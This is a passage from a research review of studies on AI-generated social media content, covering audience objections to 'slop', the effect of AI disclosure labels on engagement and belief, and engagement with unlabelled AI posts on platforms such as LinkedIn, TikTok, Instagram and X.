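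Only 35 of the 516 posts and comments objected to content simply because AI made it. In one discussion, commenters liked an AI image's message of acceptance for trans children but wanted a human artist to redraw the picture. Even a perfect image generator would not satisfy people with this objection. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* raised similar concerns about AI replacing human creativity, and also about its use of water and energy. Several said they struggled to tell AI images from real ones when scrolling quickly.

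People who complained about algorithmic overreach blamed the platforms. They described clicking "not interested" hundreds of times, or deleting ten years of viewing history, and still getting the same videos. A setting that reliably kept AI videos out of the feed might matter more to them than a label. In the 24 posts and comments about avoiding or fighting slop, people wrote about blocking accounts, cancelling subscriptions and moving to other platforms. The posts don't show whether people actually did these things, and one person was only considering a switch to cable television.

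Li and Banks's sample includes 68 expressions of enjoyment, about 13% of the total. Some people called the videos funny, cute or a guilty pleasure, while others argued that a video they liked couldn't be slop because it was good. The number is surprising because the sample left out people who liked an AI video unless they called it slop or argued that it wasn't. The sample therefore can't show what share of users enjoy AI content, and the true share could well be higher than 13%.

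### Slop as a judgement by the audience

Li and Banks define slop as AI content that has defects of this kind, that platforms help to spread, and that audiences argue over. They conclude that low quality alone doesn't make content slop. A video that one viewer considers slop can be another's favourite.

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, put more weight on how people produce slop. They say that typical slop looks competent but lacks substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. They also argue that it meets a real demand, because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. On this view, a video can be slop even if a viewer enjoys it, whereas the Reddit users who defended their favourites thought that enjoying a video meant it wasn't slop.

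Viewers' judgement also depends on what they expect from a platform. In Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026), the political scientist Emily Thorson says that people who open a short-video app purely for entertainment need only ask whether a video entertains them, while those who came to learn something or to connect with a community may mind AI more. Interviews with Chinese video creators in *AI passing and invisible authenticity labor* are consistent with this. Where audiences expected a personal voice and real experience, creators feared that admitting to AI use could ruin their reputation, so they worked to make it unnoticeable.

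"How often do you see AI slop?" is a poor survey question for measuring how much AI content there is. Willison and deepfates, two early advocates of the word, said that not all AI content is slop, according to Scientific American, but many people now use the word more loosely. A rise in the share who report seeing slop could mean that there is more AI content, that its quality has fallen, or that more people have learned the word.

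### Hostile comments under AI posts

Angry comments are often the most visible sign of a backlash against an AI video. They show that some viewers object, and often why, but not how common the objection is, because viewers who liked the video or scrolled past it may not comment. If a video has a million views and 2,000 hostile comments from different people, 0.2% of views led to a complaint. The remaining views include those of people who disliked the video but didn't comment, enjoyed it, or never noticed that AI had made it.

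An accusation of AI use isn't good evidence about the post either. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) examines 25 million comments from 2023 to 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum. The share of AI accusations that used insulting labels grew more than tenfold on both sites, while older words for fake posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise. Features of the writing did not reliably separate AI text from human text, and the study concludes that accusers had moved from detecting AI towards policing who may take part in a discussion.

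Results also depend on which communities are studied. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found candidate communities on Reddit by searching for terms such as "ban AI", "AI art theft" and "clanker", an insult for AI systems. This is a sensible way to study hostility, but it would greatly exaggerate how common hostility is among ordinary users. Tone can be hard to read even in these communities. In one that the researchers screened, 18 of 20 sampled posts had only a title, and it was unclear from the title whether the poster was sincere or joking.

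### Rising satisfaction with social media

Satisfaction with social media rose slightly from 2025 to 2026, whereas we would expect it to fall if AI content were spoiling social media for most people. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a private company that surveys customers about products and services, gave social media 74 out of 100 (ACSI, 2025). In 2026 the score rose by 1% to 75, in a study of 30,886 customers described in 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real*. Satisfaction across the US economy fell from 76.9 in the second quarter of 2025 to 76.1 a year later (Fornell, 2026).

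Ruby Thelot, a professor at New York University, used the score in an article for the venture capital firm a16z to argue that platforms have not got worse for their users. 404 Media calls this cherry-picking. Customers also gave scores between 68 and 84 to details such as loading speed, ease of navigation and app reliability. 404 Media agrees that the apps work well, but says that this isn't what people are angry about.

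The objection is fair but overstated. The same list includes the freshness, relevance and variety of the content, ratings that a lot of repetitive AI videos ought to lower. ACSI (2026) presents the detailed ratings as an addition to its satisfaction scores, so a user who was sick of slop could have given a low overall score however well the app worked. The polls that 404 Media cites in reply don't isolate AI either. In one, by Reuters and Ipsos, 35% said social media stressed them out and 52% said they spent too much time on it, complaints that people could have made long before AI videos appeared.

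The one-point rise in the ACSI score is small, and improvements to the apps could have hidden a decline in content. ACSI surveys current customers, so dissatisfied users who had already left would no longer lower the score. The rise is also compatible with Gartner's finding that about half of consumers think AI has made content worse, because a person can believe that and still be fairly satisfied with the app as a whole.

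## How an AI label changes readers' reactions

When people learn that AI made a post, they usually think less of it or of whoever posted it. It is less clear whether they also like and share it less. Some studies found a large drop in engagement, and others found a small one or none. The studies used different posts and label wordings, and didn't all measure the same thing.

### Likes on TikTok before and after disclosure

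Most studies of labels ask people how they would respond to a post. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) also looked at what people actually did, comparing responses to TikTok posts before and after TikTok began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. The final version, published in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Disclosed posts received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers by Science Says.

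Simply comparing labelled and unlabelled posts can't isolate the label's effect, because creators who use AI might have less devoted followers or make duller videos. The policy change allows a better comparison. People were posting AI content on TikTok before they had to disclose it, and those earlier posts show roughly how AI content does when viewers don't know it's AI. If AI posts lose likes once disclosure begins and other posts don't, the label is a likely reason.

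However, AI images may have lost their novelty at the same time, which would have reduced likes on AI posts even without a label. Creators may also have started making different posts. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* reports that when creators expected a label, most of them left the creative work to the AI. Audiences noticed the difference in the images whether or not they saw a label. Worse posts could therefore explain some of the drop in likes on TikTok.

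Creators also decide whether to disclose AI use. TikTok gave them a switch to turn on for content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. Creators who expected a label to lose them the most likes had the most reason to leave the switch off, so labelled posts may not be typical of AI posts.

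This kind of selection might explain an odd result from another video platform. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compared categories where AI videos were common with those where they were rare. After a disclosure policy began, AI videos had fewer plays and likes overall, but labelled ones drew more engagement than unlabelled ones. Li and colleagues see these preliminary results as a sign that openness reduces distrust, though creators who disclose may simply make better videos.

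Likes would also fall if TikTok showed labelled posts to fewer people. TikTok states on its support page that turning on the label doesn't affect distribution, according to GearBriefly (2026). But if the app promotes posts that do well with their first viewers, a slight reluctance to engage among those viewers could lead the app to show the post to fewer people, reducing its likes further.

### Effort and the connection to the creator

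Carney and colleagues' eight experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researchers decided which participants saw a disclosure. They also registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Disclosure reduced engagement in these experiments too.

Carney and colleagues' proposed explanation is that disclosure weakens the parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond a viewer feels with a creator who doesn't know them. Participants felt 14.5% less connected to creators who disclosed AI use and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. The researchers conclude that lower perceived effort partly explains the weaker connection. They also examined three rival explanations (doubts about the quality of the content, wariness of anything artificial, and a general aversion to AI) and found that none explained the drop.

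The best evidence for the role of effort comes from changing the disclosure's wording. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, which are AI editing tools, participants assumed that the creator had worked harder. The difference in connection then disappeared. However, mentioning Photoshop suggests that the creator started from her own picture and used AI only to edit it, so participants may also have been reacting to how much of the post was hers.

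Effort probably matters more for some accounts than others. In late 2025, the fashion house Valentino ran a handbag campaign that was clearly labelled as AI-generated. Sherlock Communications reports that followers objected because it clashed with the craftsmanship they associated with the brand. Science Says suggests that the effect might not hold for accounts whose followers expect AI, or for technical posts from institutions, where few people feel a personal bond.

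### Emotional posts and AI-assisted posts

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether reactions to an AI label depend on the kind of post. In two online experiments, 325 and 371 participants viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was the same under each label. Some of it was emotional, like a travel influencer's sunset, and some was rational, like a plain description of a product.

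The table shows how much emotional engagement (how people felt about the content) fell compared with the human-created label. The figures come from Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' employer, Copenhagen Business School.

| Content | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | About 24 percentage points lower | About 46 percentage points lower |
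| Rational | About 13 percentage points lower | About 27 percentage points lower |

The AI-enhanced label had about half the negative effect of the AI-generated label, though its effect on emotional posts was nearly as large as the AI-generated label's effect on rational posts. Participants were also less willing to like or share the labelled posts. The percentages in the table describe feelings, so they aren't comparable with the 7 to 8% fall in TikTok likes.

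Wessel's explanation is similar to Carney and colleagues'. People expect a real person behind an emotional post, so they mind more when that person seems to be missing. When AI only refines someone's work, the person is still there. But in an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that senders faced an "AI penalty" for messages written with AI assistance as well as for wholly AI-written ones.

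For emotional posts, the Copenhagen researchers also varied when people saw the label. When participants learned about the AI only after looking at an AI-enhanced post, the loss shrank by about 13 points, roughly half of the original 24. For fully AI-generated posts, a late label was just as damaging as an early one. Wessel suggests that people who discover afterwards that AI made the whole post may feel deceived.

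Platforms already delay some labels in effect, by putting them in a menu or an expanded description that many viewers will never open. Wessel cites figures from Meta that he says show only about 0.006% of users engaging with its AI labels. More people than that must have noticed a label, since someone can read one without tapping on it.

An AI label doesn't always do more damage to emotional content. *When the news comes from a bot* (2025) compared factual, conspiratorial and partisan news in three experiments with 1,600 people. Readers rated articles lower if they carried an AI label, even when the facts were correct. But the effect was weaker for the conspiratorial and partisan articles, which people were still keen to engage with and share. Who wrote a text may matter less when it makes readers angry at a political opponent than when it describes a personal experience, such as watching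 a sunset.

### Misleading images

Labels on misleading images change people's beliefs more than their intentions to engage with a post. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

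Every label reduced belief, but some wordings reduced it more than others. The table shows the change in belief, measured in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no label.

| Content of the label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Generated using AI | October | −0.14 |
| Reviewed by independent fact-checkers (headed "False") | October | −0.23 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | October | −0.27 |
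| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | December | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | December | −0.34 |

A change of −0.14 is small. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 56% of the people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw the plain AI label. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

On average across all the labels, people were slightly less likely to say they would like the post (by 0.17 standard deviations in October and 0.09 in December) or share it (by 0.15 and 0.11). Their willingness to comment didn't change significantly. The plain AI labels had little effect on any of these intentions, so the labels that warned of manipulation or deception probably account for much of the average drop.

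Tubefilter (2026) cites this result as a sign that TikTok's AI labels aren't as effective as the company wants, but that depends on what the labels are for. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a label about how someone made a post might be meant to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing it. In that case, the label hasn't failed if a cartoon of a cat gets as many likes as before. It's a bigger problem when people keep sharing a fake photograph of an arrest, and the stronger wording seems to work better for posts like that.

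Other experiments have found little change in engagement. Sherlock Communications describes one with 911 participants in which labels helped people recognise AI content but didn't significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't affect engagement. However, this compares labels with each other, so it doesn't show how engagement would differ without a label.

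### Policy arguments

A label may also leave a written argument as persuasive as it would be without one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) chose four policies on which few people already had firm opinions, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and had GPT-4o write messages in favour of them. The 1,601 American participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

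The message raised support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96 points). Even a 1.73-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the message's effect. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

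About 95% of participants in the AI group accepted that AI had written the message, so ignoring or disbelieving the label doesn't explain this result. The AI label may have carried a small penalty. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who didn't believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one.

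The experiment's wording, "expert AI model", favoured the AI because it sounds more impressive than any label a platform would put on a post. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can assess without trusting the author. Gallegos and colleagues expect the label to count more against AI messages that imitate personal stories.

### Why the results differ

Differences in sample size may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose that 10% of viewers like a post without a label, and that a label lowers this by 7.5%, as on TikTok, to 9.25%. An experiment in which each person sees one post would need about 24,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rating scales pick up small changes better than a simple yes or no, but an experiment with 911 people could still easily find no significant change even if there is a real effect that shows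 up across a million posts.

Sample size can't explain why the Copenhagen experiments found such large drops with under 700 people. The outcome each study measured probably matters. Whether a person made a creator's post directly affects how readers feel about it, but it affects their belief in a claim less, because an AI image can illustrate a true event. People also share posts for reasons that have little to do with who made them or whether they are true, for example because a picture is funny or supports their side. If hardly anyone in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments wanted to share a dubious image even without a label, a label couldn't reduce sharing by much.

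The content differs in a similar way. Carney and colleagues studied creators, whose followers may feel that they know them, while the policy messages came from an expert no participant had heard of, so readers had no bond with the expert to lose. Readers can also check whether the argument for paying student-athletes makes sense, which they can't do with a stranger's feelings about a holiday.

Wording affects how much of the work people attribute to the AI and how good they expect it to be. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which 479 people on a Chinese survey platform saw a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. A headline disclosing that the video was AI-generated increased their intention to engage with it but lowered their opinion of its quality. Among people who thought highly of AI's abilities, the headline increased both their intention to engage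 and their opinion of the quality. The novelty of AI video and the subject may both have helped, since a product presentation has little of the personal content that suffered most in the Copenhagen study.

Researchers also make sure that participants in experiments see the label, whereas many users of a real app scroll past it. If only half of TikTok's viewers noticed the disclosure, an overall drop of 7.5% in likes would mean a drop of about 15% among those who noticed it. A more prominent label could therefore reduce likes further without changing anyone's attitude to AI.

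### Unlabelled images in a feed with labels

Because platforms label only some AI posts, users might conclude that everything without a label is real. In a 2026 conference paper, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts in Instagram's format, mostly about politics. Six had AI-generated or AI-altered images, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, and six had real news photographs. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened.

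The "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely), or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label had almost exactly the same effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful. But the text under "Misleading" also disclosed that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups received the same basic information.

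Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of the direct effect. Whether this is harmful depends on which images people came to trust more. Ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024, which is welcome because people often mistake them for AI images. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show whether the effect differed between the two kinds of image.

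The net effect also depends on how many AI images a platform labels. If labels lower belief in each labelled AI image by 0.091 and raise belief in each unlabelled one by 0.019, they increase overall belief in AI images only when the platform labels fewer than about one in six. If the gain is 0.011, the limit is about one in nine. Instagram's labelling rate of 14% in Indicator's second audit falls between these limits. This is only a rough guide, because participants saw labels on half of the AI images, and rarer labels might have less influence on how people judge unlabelled images. The researchers also asked participants to judge whether the events were real, which people scrolling through a feed may not do.

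Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that labelling real photographs "human-made" might remove this side effect. Earlier research on fact-checking found a similar one, in which warnings on some headlines made the others seem truer. Adding "verified" labels to checked headlines removed it. For photographs, someone would have to confirm that each one was real.

### When nobody mentions AI

Most AI text on social media carries no label, and readers seem to treat unlabelled AI text as human-written. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that Alex had generated it with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could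 be either. They told a fourth group nothing about how Alex had written it.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, where 0 is the average for all participants.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
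| Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the email | −0.94 |

The average participant who believed that Alex had written the email rated Alex higher than about 95% of those who knew that AI had written it. In their own words, participants in the AI group called Alex lazy and insincere. Ratings from the group given no information did not differ statistically significantly from those of the group that believed Alex had written the email. This suggests that the "human-created" label in the Copenhagen experiments gave posts little advantage over unlabelled ones, at least if people react to pictures as they do to emails.

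The group that knew it could be either was somewhat warier. Zhu and Molnar estimated how likely these participants thought AI was by assuming that their impression was a weighted average of the impressions in the human and AI groups:

implied probability of AI = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.20

With unrounded figures, the result is 19.4%. So even after being reminded that AI might have written the email, people reacted as if the chance were only about one in five. Meanwhile, 46% of participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

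Asking people about authorship may make them suspicious. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 31% of the participants who saw no label thought, when asked, that AI had written the policy message. In Zhu and Molnar's study, participants given no information rated Alex before they were asked anything about AI, which is closer to how people read a feed.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different scenarios, including a social media post about a summer internship, a text message apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the results were the same. This time, participants also estimated how much time and thought the sender had put in and how well the message reflected the sender's real feelings. Lower ratings for thought and for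 how well the message reflected those feelings fully explained the penalty for AI use. In Carney and colleagues' experiments, lower ratings for effort explained only part of the weaker connection.

People who often used AI were no more suspicious than anyone else when nobody mentioned AI. They were slightly more forgiving when they knew it had been used, according to Molnar in The Conversation.

All the scenarios were imaginary, and participants had no reason to look for signs of AI. The accusations under real posts show that some readers become suspicious even without a label. The AI condition was also extreme, since Alex had not changed a word, and many people who post AI text do at least some of the work themselves. Still, if most readers assume that a person wrote what they read, a creator who admits to using AI takes a penalty she could probably avoid by not mentioning it. Molnar argues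 that this puts people who can't or won't use AI at a disadvantage, because those who use it secretly seem more articulate at little risk to their reputation.

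## How much engagement unlabelled AI posts receive

Readers often respond to unlabelled AI posts about as much as to other posts, and slightly more on LinkedIn. Results from other platforms are mixed. Experimental evidence also suggests that AI can make people more active in a discussion while lowering their opinion of it.

### Comparing posts by the same author

Wu and colleagues ran EditLens on 995,629 public LinkedIn posts that 420,288 authors published between June 2025 and February 2026. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, while the top 1% had at least 5,074. To keep a few viral posts from dominating the results, the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each count.

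A famous executive gets more likes than a junior recruiter whatever either of them writes, and the two may also differ in how much they use AI. The main analysis therefore compares each post with the same author's other posts, which leaves 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. In simplified form, the model is:

log(1 + engagement) = author's usual level + 0.152 × (post's AI score − author's average AI score) + adjustments for month and weekday

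A score 0.1 higher raises the logarithm by 0.0152, which means about 1.5% more engagement. Reactions also rose by 1.5%, and comments by 1.9%. The differences are small. If the hiring manager's posts usually get 76 reactions and comments, a post scoring 0.8 would get about six more than one scoring 0.3.

For each 0.1 increase in AI score, posts were also 3.0% longer and 11.9% less likely to contain a link. Both differences favour engagement, because a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement and a post with a link got 17% less. Wu and colleagues estimated how much of the association between AI score and engagement ten such features could account for. For each feature, they multiplied its change as the AI score rises by the associated change in engagement. For length, this gives 0.291 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09, or about 60% of the total association of 0.152.

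| Feature | Share of the association with engagement |
|---|---|
| Post length | 59.9% |
| Links | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | −3.2% |
| Positive or negative tone | −3.1% |
| All ten features | 92.4% |

Explicit requests to comment, share or follow account for only about 2.5% of the association. The rest of the 4.8% arises because AI posts end with a question less often, and posts that end with a question get less engagement. Asking for comments seems to work, but only 3% of posts do it.

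The calculation doesn't prove that AI attracts readers by making posts longer. The manager might use a chatbot when she has a lot to say, such as when she announces a big project, and that post might have been long and popular without the chatbot.

### Why other comparisons give different answers

Wu and colleagues also report what happens with other comparisons. The table shows the change in each measure for an AI score 0.1 higher.

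| Posts compared | Engagement | Reactions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, no adjustments | −1.2% | −2.9% | +10.2% |
| All posts, adjusted for followers, month and weekday | +0.9% | −0.6% | +10.0% |
| All posts, also adjusted for length, links, topic and other features | −2.6% | −3.4% | +3.4% |
| Same author's posts, adjusted for month and weekday | +1.5% | +1.5% | +1.9% |
| Same author's posts, also adjusted for length, links, topic and other features | Under +0.1% | Under +0.1% | +0.4% |

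Taken alone, the first row would support the conclusion that AI posts get less engagement, and the fourth would support the opposite. The first row mixes the effect of AI with differences between authors. Authors who use more AI tend to get fewer reactions but many more comments. They also ask for comments more often. The fifth of authors with the highest scores do so in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the fifth with the lowest. One popular post, for example, offers a way to make money on LinkedIn to anyone who comments "TRUST". Across all posts, requests for comments and closing questions account for only about a tenth of the association between AI use and comments.

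The fourth row is the better guide to how the manager's AI-assisted posts tend to do compared with her others, because it includes the effect of their extra length. The figure in the fifth row, which is almost zero, is closer to the effect of AI wording alone. If many readers recognised AI wording and withheld their likes because of it, that figure should be negative, unless they also liked something else about the writing.

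Detector errors make both rows less certain. Random errors in the AI scores tend to hide a real association, while systematic errors could create a false one if EditLens gives higher scores to long posts without links regardless of who wrote them. Repeating the comparison on posts from before ChatGPT would help settle this, since any association there must come from detector errors.

LinkedIn's ranking system also complicates the results, because it determines how many people see each post. The study counts reactions and comments, not the share of viewers who responded. An extra 1.5% could therefore mean that readers were slightly more willing to respond, or that LinkedIn showed the post to slightly more people. Links might reduce engagement because LinkedIn ranks posts with links lower, or because readers follow the link and don't come back to press "like".

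Users may also put more work into the posts they use AI for, or publish them when they most want attention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their data.

### Authors whose AI use rose or fell

To see what happens as authors change their habits, Wu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the time between each author's first and last post, for 44,936 authors with at least four posts. The table shows how the second half differed.

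| Change from first half to second | AI score rose by at least 0.1 (6,616 authors) | Changed by less than 0.02 (9,460 authors) | Fell by at least 0.1 (6,314 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |
| Total words written | +22.8% | −6.8% | +2.7% |

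The score changes in the first and last columns may be due to chance rather than to authors taking up or giving up AI. The median author had only seven posts, so the average for each half of an author's posts often rests on three or four. The first group's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and the last group's fell from 0.58 to 0.41. Two groups of similar size would show opposite changes like these if many authors used AI for only some of their posts and chance decided which half those posts fell in. In that case, the engagement figures mostly repeat the earlier comparison between posts by the same author.

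The evidence that AI makes authors more productive is also weaker than it looks. Authors whose scores fell posted more often too, so AI can't be the only reason for the increase in the first column. The gain in engagement depends on the sample. Among 123,166 authors with at least two posts, those whose scores rose gained only 0.9% more than those whose scores barely changed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The loss among authors whose scores fell was more consistent, at 8% to 10% in every sample.

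### Medium, Instagram and X

On Medium, a site for longer articles, AI posts did much worse. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) compared 16,600 articles, half of which a detector had classified as AI-generated. The articles classified as AI-generated averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, compared with 128 and 7.4 for the others. Among authors with more than 5,000 followers, they still averaged 127 likes, compared with 212. But the two groups of articles had different authors, and those who rely on AI may be less skilled or committed writers. Medium's readers may also be harder to please, or get less from the extra length that seems to help on LinkedIn.

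For images, the format seems to matter more than whether AI made them. *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the social media conference ICWSM, analysed 239,526 images about the US presidential election posted on Instagram between April and August 2024. A detector from OpenAI identified AI images, and a chatbot model identified memes. After adjustment for follower count, memes got 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more likes and comments than other posts, while AI images that weren't memes got fewer.

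AI memes received more engagement than the separate effects of being AI-made and being a meme would predict, but they may still have received less than ordinary memes. For example, if being a meme adds 30 likes, being AI-made subtracts 10 and the combination adds back 5, an AI meme gets 25 more likes than a plain photograph but 5 fewer than an ordinary meme. Chang and colleagues describe the combination's boost as slight, but they are inconsistent about whether it is larger for likes or comments.

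Many viewers probably knew that AI had made these memes, even without a label. One showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg being prepared for a debate. People can share such a picture because they find it funny, and the use of AI may be part of the joke. The study also didn't compare images from the same account, so the popularity of accounts that use AI could explain some of the pattern.

On X, AI-made misinformation spreads further than other misinformation. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers over 150,000 posts with misleading images or videos that users had corrected through X's Community Notes. AI images were 1.56 times as common in the top 1% of image posts by engagement as in all image posts in the dataset, and the equivalent figure for AI videos was 1.25. Engagement with the AI posts was mostly likes, with relatively fewer replies and reposts.

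*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also estimates views. AI-made misleading posts got about 19% more likes than other misleading posts but 12% more views, which works out to about 6% more likes per view. Much of the advantage in likes may therefore come from more people seeing the posts, although early likes can also lead X to show a post more widely. Both studies include only posts that someone thought misleading enough to correct, so they don't cover ordinary AI posts. Users may also be more likely to correct an AI image once it has gone viral.

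### AI-written titles for a million video makers

Unlike the studies described so far, a field experiment from August 2023 can show whether AI caused a difference in engagement, though only for video titles. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which ran on a short-video platform in Asia with over 300 million daily users. The platform randomly chose 1,024,940 of about two million video makers and offered them an AI-written title whenever they uploaded a video. They could use, change or delete it. Viewers saw no sign that AI had written a title.

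Videos by people with access to the tool got 1.6% more "valid watches" (for most videos, views of at least seven seconds), and total watching time rose by 0.9%. For videos whose makers used the AI title unchanged, the estimated gains were 7.1% and 4.1%.

The AI titles helped the platform's recommendation system find suitable viewers, because the system uses titles to work out what a video is about. The tool raised the share of videos with a title from 59% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues found that the system predicted more accurately who would like or share a video when the video was in the group with access to the tool. Viewers probably weren't responding to better writing, since titles appeared in small type in a corner of the screen and many videos had none.

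When makers would otherwise have written their own title, using the AI's reduced valid watches by an estimated 38%. AI titles that makers heavily revised did better than those they left unchanged, but the makers who revised them may also have made better videos. The title generator dates from 2023, so a current one might write titles that do no worse than people's. A more lasting finding is that AI can raise engagement through the ranking system, even if viewers hardly notice what it wrote.

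### More activity, lower opinions

Likes and comments don't reliably show whether readers were satisfied with a post. Someone may like a LinkedIn post because they enjoyed it, want to support a colleague or hope the author will return the favour. A comment may be a complaint, or the word "TRUST" typed to get a free guide. Readers who found a post tedious usually don't respond at all. Measuring satisfaction requires asking people, and Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) did so in an experiment with 680 US participants, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*.

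Participants discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income in groups of five on a site resembling Reddit, spending ten minutes on each topic. The researchers randomly assigned each group either no AI or one of four tools: a chat assistant, a tool that suggested complete replies, one that gave feedback on drafts, and one that offered ideas for starting a conversation.

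All four tools made comments longer. The average length rose from about 19 words to 29 with the chat assistant. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly within groups and made comments more likely to get a reply. Participants who had the chat assistant or suggested replies said AI would make them more willing to join online discussions.

Yet every tool led to more "dislike" reactions, and none improved participants' overall opinion of the comments they read. Groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated the comments as less informative and lower in quality than groups without AI did. Participants also gave lower ratings to the replies they received, except in the groups with suggested replies. Møller and colleagues report that the discussion got worse even among people who weren't using the tools.

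Suspicion may explain some of the lower ratings. Nobody told participants which comments involved AI, but those who had an AI tool could guess that others had one too. They suspected 38% to 44% of the other participants of using AI, compared with 14% in groups without AI tools. In the chat groups, only 13% to 16% of comments shared wording directly with the assistant's answers, so participants may have been marking down text that people had largely written themselves. The experiment was also short, and its site had no system for promoting some comments over others.

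In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on simulated platforms. AI summaries led people to write better comments but engage less, so a platform that judged such a feature only by engagement would drop it.

Likes on AI posts may be sincere. In *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement*, consumers in an experiment preferred GPT-4's posts to those that companies had written. Some AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn may be clearer than those written without AI.

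### How authors can gain while the feed gets worse

Using AI can bring an author extra engagement, but it also makes the feed more crowded for everyone who scrolls past her posts. Suppose that 100 authors compete for 5,000 reactions a week and get 50 each. If one of them uses AI to make her posts 10% more attractive than the rest, she gets about 55, and the other 99 together lose about five. If all of them do the same and the total number of reactions stays the same, each gets 50 again, but readers have longer posts to get through. An author who then gave up AI would fall to about 45, so each has a reason to keep using it even if all of them preferred the old feed.

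The LinkedIn results fit the first part of this story, since an author's AI-assisted posts get slightly more engagement than her others, but they can't be used to test the second part. Older posts had had more time to collect reactions, so Wu and colleagues had to subtract the general level of engagement in each week before comparing the two halves of each author's history. This also removed any decline that affected all authors equally.

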